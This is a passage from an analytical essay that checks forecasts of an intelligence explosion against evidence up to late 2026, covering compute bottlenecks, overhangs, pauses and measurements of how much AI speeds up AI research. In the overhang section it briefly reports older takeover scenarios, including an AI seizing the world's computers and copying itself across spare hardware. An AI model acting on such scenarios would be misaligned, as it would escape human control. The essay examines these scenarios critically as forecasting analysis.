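Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts" that soon end. Suppose a model needs two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Some software is also close to its limit. A program that uses half of what a chip can deliver can at most double its speed. A few months of rapid gains from AI-written optimisations would therefore be poor evidence of an explosion.

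Long training runs are also a constraint, although developers can sometimes improve an existing model instead, as Chan and colleagues note. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a change improved a model. It also cites METR's pilot study, in which the median AI forecasting specialist saw a 20% chance that six years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would soon take only two, and the median superforecaster saw an 8% chance. These estimates also reflect doubts about how good AI will become, so they are weak evidence about bottlenecks in particular.

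### Training data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Developers have responded to the shortage of text much as Yudkowsky said capable agents would, by training models on text written by other models and on tasks with checkable answers. Training on checkable tasks should suit much of AI research, because an AI agent can make a change and test whether it helped. The shortage of text may therefore matter less than the shortage of quick, reliable feedback in fields such as biology.

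Data could still limit an explosion in a less obvious way. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering out bad internet text looks like a one-time gain, but developers can keep creating new practice tasks, perhaps with help from AI.

### Chips and electricity

The same chips have to run automated researchers, test their ideas and serve customers. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's working day corresponds to 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But running that many would use every chip, leaving none for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI already used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, and only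 10% for the final training of released models.

Adding more chips requires money, electricity and somewhere to put them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. The supply of compute still grew quickly. In "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

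Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an explosion driven by software alone, which by definition happens without more chips, would fail for lack of them. If capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. Nobody thinks the real relationship is that strict, but the formula is a simple way to picture Gundlach's finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

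### Physical experiments and adoption by firms

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so slow laboratory work doesn't hold it back much. But Chan and colleagues note that even an AI far beyond human ability might not greatly accelerate other technologies, because experiments take time, somebody has to produce specialised materials, and new products have to comply with regulation. These delays could also make an explosion more dangerous. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. Nobody has built the protein-designing AI that Yudkowsky described, which would escape most of these limits.

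Ordinary firms have been very slow to adopt AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

Slow adoption helps explain why AI has had so little effect on economic growth, but it hasn't stopped AI companies from using their own tools. Investors, rather than current customers, fund most of these companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms with little effect on the rest of the economy. Slow adoption would become a bottleneck for AI research only if investors lost patience.

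### Counter-reactions in 2026

Chollet didn't say what form his antagonistic processes would take. Aghion and colleagues suggest one that works through the market. If AI makes each invention obsolete almost immediately, firms earn too little from inventions to pay for the human part of research, and innovation slows. AI companies showed no sign of this in 2026, when they were still raising enormous sums. The political reaction was much more visible:

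- On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare (October 2026), in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", regards the result as licensing in practice.
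- In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to support an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development.
- In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios (December 2026), in "AI leaders beg".
- In November, Amodei proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

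None of this seems to have slowed AI research. The withdrawal lasted 19 days and applied to models that Anthropic had already released. METR's November update showed no slowdown in the growth of task lengths. The calls for a slowdown had not become law, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the restrictions, but any effect was too small to see. Delayed releases could still slow research later, because they reduce the revenue that pays for more compute.

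A compulsory wait in each round of AI improvement would be a bottleneck. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord mentions enforced pauses and monthly speed limits as possible restrictions. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds a year, however capable the AI became. But four very large improvements in a year could still amount to an intelligence explosion.

It would also have to bind every leading company. As Pistillo and colleagues explain, a company that held back alone would give up more each year as automation advanced. This may be why the heads of competing laboratories asked for a slowdown instead of slowing down on their own.

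### Scoring the bottlenecks

Chollet's general claim that some bottleneck will always appear is too vague to score. Particular bottlenecks are easier to judge.

| Claim | Whose side | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without more compute for experiments, AI researchers cannot speed up progress much | Chollet, Epoch AI | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| A shortage of training data stops progress | Chollet | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
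| Shortages of chips and electricity hold back AI | Chollet | Partly held | Partly held |
| Physical experiments limit how much a superhuman AI can speed up other technologies | Aghion and colleagues | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| Slow adoption by firms limits AI's effect on the economy | Aghion and colleagues | Held | Held |
| Slow adoption by firms holds back AI research | Chollet | Failed | Failed |
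| Counter-reactions arise | Chollet | Partly held | Held |
| Counter-reactions stop AI from improving itself | Chollet | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

Chollet gets credit for predicting counter-reactions, although opposition to a powerful new technology was a fairly safe prediction. At the end of 2025 the opposition was mostly local resistance to data centres and early transparency laws. By December 2026 people, including some who ran the companies pursuing self-improvement, were reacting to self-improvement itself.

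The first row matters most for an intelligence explosion, and AI companies could do a lot to settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress, Chollet's bottleneck is already close.

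## Whether spare computing power would cause a jump

A compute overhang is a stock of available computing power much larger than AI currently uses. The worry is that a breakthrough in AI software could suddenly exploit it and have huge effects almost at once. If chips were scarce, the company that made the breakthrough would have few machines to run it on.

People use the word "overhang" for three claims:

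- Idle hardware: by the time somebody works out the software for human-level AI, the world will have far more computing power than the software needs.
- Unspent money: developers could afford to train much larger models than they do, and may suddenly decide to.
- Cheap copies: training a model takes so much more computing than running it that whoever trains the first AGI can immediately run a huge number of copies.

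These claims need separate scores. In 2026, for example, chips were scarce but copies were cheap.

### Idle hardware

The argument about idle hardware is older than the debate of 2017 to 2019. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. They argued that if the software is easy, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as a big enough computer is affordable, leaving little computing power for copies, so an explosion can at first grow only as fast as the hardware. If the software is hard, computers will keep getting cheaper until someone has the crucial insight, and the resulting AI can then run in many copies or at great speed. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

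Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was more definite. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes him as saying that every year without the right algorithm adds to the overhang. He thought the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, and would find "an Internet worth of computers to take over".

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term "computing overhang" in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave the clearest definition in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). They supposed that Moore's law continues but the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". Once somebody finds them, AIs could copy themselves across the cheap hardware and soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) also describes the alternative, in which the software comes first and the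 first powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare.

Better software can get much more out of the same machine. *Computing overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. But the gain from algorithms works out to about one doubling a year, so it could easily have come from steady improvement rather than a sudden jump.

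Critics doubted that anyone would leave useful hardware idle. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, found it surprising that, if hardware was cheap and helpful, a project would reach human-level AI without already using a lot of it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that researchers with a promising design wouldn't spend years developing it on primitive machines and then scale it up at the last moment.

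The critics have been right about hardware so far. Deep learning works better with more computing power, so developers bought AI chips about as fast as factories could make them. By Epoch AI's estimate, quarterly sales of computing power were still growing 2.5-fold a year, and demand grew even faster. Tallinn had imagined AI taking over the world's ordinary computers, but instead AI companies outbid phone makers for parts. The market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity, and it expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 (Android Authority, "New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027", December 2026).

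There could still be an overhang relative to an algorithm that nobody has found. If Yudkowsky was right in 2008 that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the time, today's data centres could run an enormous number of such minds. But any stock of computers is an overhang relative to a good enough algorithm, so this version of the claim can't be tested until somebody finds one.

### Unspent money

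OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold, while Moore's law would have given a sevenfold increase. Faster chips helped, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years.

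Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, calculated when the money would run out:

1. The compute in the largest run grows about tenfold a year.
2. The price of compute falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which is far too slow to keep up.
3. The cost of the largest run therefore rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
4. AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments that led up to it.
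5. A technology company could spend at most about $20 billion on one experiment, which the trend would reach in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years.
6. The US government could spend at most about $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that in five or six years.

Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years, so Carey thought the trend could last at most ten years. (An error in his formula for the third step makes these periods too long, but by less than 10%.) OpenAI's Greg Brockman had recently told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

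The trend had just ended. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimated that the compute in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At the old rate it would have doubled more than ten times. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). That was about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. On the old trend, the largest run by then would have used about a million petaflop/s-days.

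Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended before developers reached his limits. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars rather than billions, so companies could have spent far more. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones feared that they would. He called GPT-3 "the trigger for 100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like" and expected those projects within months. He added that governments could in principle spend even more, since the Apollo programme's share of GDP would be worth about $1 trillion today.

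Nine months later, Jones wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still thought AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but convincing the people who controlled the money was much harder than he had expected. A commenter explained that Google's researchers mostly didn't believe making models larger would lead to AGI. DeepMind's leaders, for example, thought they would have to reproduce the brain's abilities one module at a time.

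People can leave a valuable resource unused for years if they don't believe it is valuable, which partly answers the critics of the idle hardware argument. But people change their minds at different times, so spending rose over several years. Training compute has doubled roughly every six months on average since 2012, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..." (2026). Their plans for 2026, as reported in Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion, more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. These budgets also pay for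 serving customers and for things unrelated to AI, so they aren't the cost of an experiment, but they show how much he underestimated what companies would invest.

There is now much less room for a sudden increase in spending. The $740 billion is about 0.7% of world output, so a hundredfold increase would take about two-thirds of that output. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

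A single training run could still grow quickly, because companies use most of their research compute for experiments. A company that uses only about 10% of it for final training, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, could train a model with up to ten times as much compute without buying any chips, if it could connect the machines and was willing to stop its experiments. At one doubling every six months, a tenfold increase is about 20 months' growth at once. That would be an unwelcome surprise, but it is far short of the ten years' growth that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

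### Cheap copies

The claim about copies, unlike the other two, doesn't depend on anyone having left hardware or money unused. AI Impacts discussed two versions of it in its 2018 list of arguments for a discontinuity. The first, "deployment scaling", is that developing the first AGI takes a great deal of effort but copying it takes very little, so there could soon be a huge number of them. The second, "train vs. test", is that anyone with enough hardware to find and train an AGI must have enough to run vast numbers of copies.

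The number of copies is easy to estimate for a language model. Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more. OpenAI counted operations in the same way in 2018.

Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens in T seconds, and each copy then processes r tokens a second. The training computers perform 6ND/T operations a second, and each copy needs 2Nr, so

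number of copies = (6ND/T) / (2Nr) = 3D / (T · r).

The hardware that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days could then run about 770,000 copies of it, each producing 10 tokens a second. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionately more computing both to train and to run.

Ten tokens a second is about seven words a second, faster than people talk. A copy that ran nonstop would process 864,000 tokens a day. If the model was as good as a researcher, and a researcher's working day corresponds to 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assumed in their estimate for OpenAI, the 770,000 copies would do the work of about 1.3 million people. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimated a somewhat higher number, in the millions of copies.

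The calculation assumes that

- all the training computers run copies, so none of them serve customers or train the next model,
- the chips do as much useful work per second when running a model as when training it, although in practice they often have to wait for data from memory,
- the copies don't have to read much, although agents often read far more than they write, and very long texts need extra computing that the formula leaves out, and
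- the company does no further training after the initial run.

The first three assumptions make the number too high. For example, if the chips did a fifth as much useful work when running the model, there would be about 150,000 copies. The last assumption makes it too low, because a company that also did a lot of reinforcement learning in the same 90 days would need more computers, which could then run more copies.

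Developers also tend to train on about 20 times as much text per parameter as was once recommended. With training compute fixed, this means a smaller model trained on about 4.5 times as many tokens (the square root of 20), and therefore about 4.5 times as many copies.

Reasoning models reduce the number of copies much more, because they may write thousands of tokens before giving an answer. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, the same computers can run only 77,000 copies that each produce 10 answer tokens a second. With 99 tokens of reasoning, the number drops to 7,700. One of o3's two runs on the first ARC test used 172 times as much compute as the other, and a factor that large would cut 770,000 copies to about 4,500.

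A new ability that depends on very long reasoning is scarce at first. Until the model gets cheaper to run, a company can run many copies with short reasoning or a few with long reasoning, but not both.

Sandberg had expected an AI at the limit of what its developers could afford to leave little computing power for copies. That made sense if the hard part was running the AI, as with a simulated brain, but it was wrong for neural networks, which take far more computing power to train than to run. A commenter on Jones's post called this the "neural net overhang" and noted that GPT-3 cost "millions of dollars to train, but pennies to run". Another person replied that the high cost of training was reassuring, since an AI that takes months to train can't quickly retrain itself. The first commenter answered that it wouldn't have to, because developers can cheaply teach a trained model a related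 task, or use it to train smaller models that cost much less to run.

### Whether copies cause a jump

AI Impacts objected that all software is easy to copy, yet new software rarely causes a discontinuity. When somebody writes a better audio player, people can install it on millions of computers within days, but those computers already have a slightly worse one. Likewise, copies of a new AI would mostly replace copies of a slightly worse AI. AI Impacts accepted that human-level AI would have caused a discontinuity if it had arrived in 2018, because computers had nothing nearly as good to run, but the AI itself would already have been far ahead of the trend. AI Impacts concluded that copying could amplify a jump, but that it was hard to see how copying could cause one.

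This describes the releases of recent years well. When a company trained a new model, its data centres were already running the previous one for millions of people. The capacity to run models also grew quickly, but without an obvious jump. "Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year..." (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents on all the chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Most of that growth came from newer chips, and Epoch AI expected the pace to slow.

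The objection is weaker when a slightly better model can do something that its predecessor couldn't do at all. A million copies of an AI that can't solve a famous mathematical problem may achieve nothing, while copies of a slightly better model could work on every such problem at once. Running many copies probably helped in this way with the wave of problems solved in 2026, but several models and a lot of long reasoning were also involved, so nobody can say how much the copies contributed.

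The same could happen in AI research. If a new model were the first that could do a researcher's whole job, the company would go from no such AI researchers to thousands or hundreds of thousands as soon as training ended. The jump would be smaller than it sounds, because the previous model would have done most of the job. But if the last human tasks had been a bottleneck, automating them could still matter a great deal. AI Impacts' objection therefore depends on Christiano's disputed premise that a slightly worse AI has almost as much impact.

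### Whether a pause builds up an overhang

The idea of an overhang later became an argument against pausing AI development. If governments banned the training of larger models for several years while factories kept making chips, developers could use all the new chips at once when the ban ended or somebody broke it. They might skip the intermediate models that would have given people some warning, so progress would come later but more suddenly. Sam Altman argued in early 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would leave less of an overhang and so make a slow takeoff more likely. The overhang argument became a common reply to an open letter that March asking developers to pause training the most powerful systems for six months.

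This is close to Sandberg's reasoning in 2010, when almost nobody was proposing a pause. He thought that if AI was likely to arrive late and suddenly, people should try to remove the obstacles to AI software sooner, while hardware was still limited. He also considered deliberately slowing Moore's law but asked who would want to do that.

The size of the overhang depends mainly on the length of the pause. The table assumes that the available compute would grow 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales in 2026. The last column also assumes that software efficiency would triple each year, roughly the recent rate, since researchers might keep finding better methods that they weren't allowed to use in large models.

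| Length of pause | Growth in compute | Growth in compute and software together |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.25-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2 years | 6-fold | 56-fold |
| 5 years | 98-fold | About 24,000-fold |

A wait of 60 to 90 days before each much stronger model, as Amodei proposed in November 2026, would therefore build up very little spare computing power. A five-year ban could build up a lot. The figures in the last column are probably too high for long pauses, however, because software progress would slow during a ban if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of it depends on training larger models.

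One reply to the argument is that chip production depends partly on AI. In 2010, Sandberg could assume that other customers would pay for better computers whatever happened in AI, but AI companies now pay for much of the growth. If a long ban made their investments less profitable, they would order fewer chips, though not immediately. Five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (October 2026), and some of those commitments last for decades. The companies could also keep selling access to existing models during a ban.

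Supporters of a pause can also point out that catching up only brings developers to about where they would have been without it. If the extra years let people solve safety problems, a fast rise in capabilities afterwards may be worth it. Critics care more about the speed of the rise, because they think people learn about safety mainly by working with each new generation of models. The two sides can agree about the size of the overhang and still disagree about the pause.

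Governments could also limit the jump by restricting chips as well as training, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Both would require them to control companies that already owned the hardware and had strong reasons to use it. The worst case would be a secret project that broke the rules, because it could use the spare computing power while everyone else waited.

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the period from 2018 to 2021, when the largest training runs hardly grew although companies could afford much larger ones. Growth then picked up again, but it didn't return to the old trend of doubling every 3.4 months. This is weak evidence that a pause wouldn't lead to a jump. However, nobody had forbidden larger runs in those years and few companies wanted them, whereas after a compulsory pause many developers would probably be waiting with their plans ready.

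### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Whose side | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power piles up unused while AI waits for better software | Tallinn | Failed | Failed |
| If it does pile up, human-level AI arrives suddenly | Sandberg, Muehlhauser and Bostrom | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| Training compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months until 2023 | Brockman | Failed | Failed |
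| That trend ends within ten years | Carey | Held | Held |
| GPT-3 leads to projects 100 times larger within months | Jones | Failed | Failed |
| The computers that train a model can run a great many copies | "Train vs. test" | Held | Held |
| Copies of a new model mostly replace a slightly worse one | AI Impacts | Held | Held |
| Copies of the first AGI cause a jump | "Deployment scaling" | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
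| A pause of several years ends in a jump | Critics of a pause | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

The first verdict covers AI as developers have built it so far. A completely different and much more efficient design could still turn the chips companies bought for language models into an overhang, and the world has far more of those chips than in 2018.

Carey deserves only modest credit for predicting that the trend would end, because costs obviously can't keep growing tenfold every year or so for long. It was harder to predict how much companies would be willing to spend, and his estimate was much too low.

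## How far AI speeds up AI research

Extra computing power can't cause an intelligence explosion unless AI does the work of improving AI. By late 2026 AI was doing a lot of that work, but different measures of its contribution gave very different results. The participants in the debate had also disagreed about how AI would take over the work.

### Four pictures of the loop

The oldest picture is the "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky coined in 1998 for a program that is slightly better than people at general problem-solving and designs a better version of itself, which then does the same. In this picture, a great deal happens soon after such a program exists, even if little happened before. Yudkowsky had loosened this picture by 2017. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he preferred to ask how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation, and he treated self-improvement as only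 one part of that question. He noted that AlphaGo Zero had improved very quickly without anything like a seed AI.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler treated AI research as a long list of tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks and testing the results, and expected AI systems to take them over one by one. Each system would provide a service, as a translation program does, and stop when it had finished the job. Better services would help developers build more services, so the feedback loop would run through the whole research process rather than through a single program, and people could go on directing it.

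Christiano argues that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research will start weakly, and his argument doesn't depend on whether one system or many do the work. If he is right, AI should speed up research noticeably while people still do a large part of it.

Chollet argued that no mind could design a greater one by itself. No person ever had, he wrote, and "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". In his view, a superhuman AI would be just as unable to build its own superior alone. It would be one more contributor to a civilisation that had long been improving its tools and would continue at about the same pace.

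Yudkowsky objected that Chollet's argument relies on the false rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero were already counterexamples in chess and Go, so Chollet needed to explain why designing AI is different. Perhaps it is, since AI research has to wait for costly experiments and a chess program doesn't. But his argument has another gap, because a company can run a huge number of copies of a model and give them all the same books and tools that people have, which makes them more like a civilisation than like one person.

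### Architecture search

In 2017, automated AI research mostly meant architecture search, in which a program looks for a better network design. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had one neural network propose designs for others. They trained each design and used its accuracy at recognising images as the reward for the network that proposed it. They tried 12,800 designs, running 800 graphics chips at once. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the images, slightly fewer than a comparable human design.

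People limited what architecture search could find by choosing the building blocks, the training method and the measure of success. The search produced better image classifiers, but these were no better at designing networks, so they did nothing to improve the next search. Architecture search did not start an explosion in the years that followed, and the design that mattered most in those years, the transformer, came from human researchers at the same company in the same year.

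### AlphaEvolve

The first well-documented case of a language model improving its own training came in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. Automatic tests run and score each version, and the system keeps the best ones as starting points for further changes. It works on any problem where a computer can score the answer.

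AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's computation. This made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also discovered a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

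Making one part of a process much faster may make the whole only slightly faster, as Amdahl's law implies. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of total training time, the routine originally took up only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

Cutting Gemini's training time by 1% saves a lot of money but is a tiny step in the progress of AI. If training efficiency roughly triples each year, the field gains 1% about every three days. The saving in labour may have mattered more, since Google DeepMind reported that optimising such a routine now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

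A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's chips. In two days, it had also found better rules for managing stored data, which had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, though one customer, the payments company Klarna, used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve looks very much like one of Drexler's services, because people choose each problem it works on and write the test.

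### Two trials with experienced programmers

AI companies' own figures can't show how much time AI saves, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The study's 16 programmers had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, each of about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to have AI use allowed or not allowed. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

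Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later AI. The gap between the programmers' perceived and actual speed is the more lasting finding, because so much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

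METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first one. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

But by then, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without it. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that the true time saving was probably larger than its estimate, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much larger.

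The tasks kept out of the trial probably matter quite a lot. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially. Those are the tasks they were most likely to keep out. Even 12% is far below what AI companies soon reported.

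### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

The two figures are rough and hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and people write a fifth of it, then people are writing 1.6 times as much as they did before Claude wrote any. Claude's true share may be nearer 90%, or the two figures may count code differently.

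Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, and the first METR trial is a good reason to agree. But the models had become much better since that trial, so it doesn't show that the staff were getting no benefit.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the estimate doesn't show that it saved four years of work.

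OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. This ratio measures effort rather than achievement, since an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI noted that they had much more computing power to run them on.

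### Choosing the next experiment

Writing code quickly helps little if the experiments are badly chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure how well AI designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, separately from how well it programs. Each trial works as follows:

1. The model under test gets a research problem, such as how to train a small language model on messy data, and describes an experiment in words.
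2. A second model, which is the same in every trial, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the result.
3. The first model studies the report and plans another experiment. It continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems and recruited 24 experts, who had the same programming model and budgets but no AI help in choosing experiments. They took the best human attempt on each problem as the benchmark and compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score.

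Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a ratio of 2.3, meaning it typically needed about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide but lies entirely above 1. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The ratio for the best models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so the models were quickly becoming much faster at reaching a given result. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration. The gain in speed helps a company that wants known improvements sooner, but a company that needs better improvements than people can find depends on the quality of the final result.

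Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI's final answers for new ideas. Most of the stronger answers combined published methods, and some changed a method, but none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' answers didn't either, and 72% of them combined known methods. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish the AI from the experts, and 40 hours of work on one chip may be too little to require or produce one.

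The problems were much tidier than research at a large company. Models could quickly get a reliable score for their work. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four of the problems, the ratio for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

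### From code to capability

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four quantities as one: the share of code that AI writes, the speed of a single task, the speed of research, and the speed at which AI's capabilities grow. A rise in one can leave the next almost unchanged.

Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day and then has an AI write another 400 lines of little value. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer has saved no time. Suppose instead that AI writes 80% of the code the engineer used to write, and that writing code took 30% of the working day. If checking the AI's code takes no time, the day's work shrinks by 24%, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. A Redwood Research blog post estimated for similar reasons that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

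Speeding up a task speeds up research only if that task was holding it up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. Computing power is another limit. Ho and Whitfill guessed that people make up a third of research input. If that is right, and Anthropic's staff really do produce four times as much, research speeds up by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

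Capability growth depends on research, the computing power used in training, and how hard the next improvement is to find. It can speed up even when AI does hardly any of the research. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes faster growth that began in April 2024, long before AI could do much of that work.

The measured speed-up also depends on the index used. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months, but outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks. If so, AI progress was accelerating most in the skills needed for AI research.

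| Quantity | Best figure by late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
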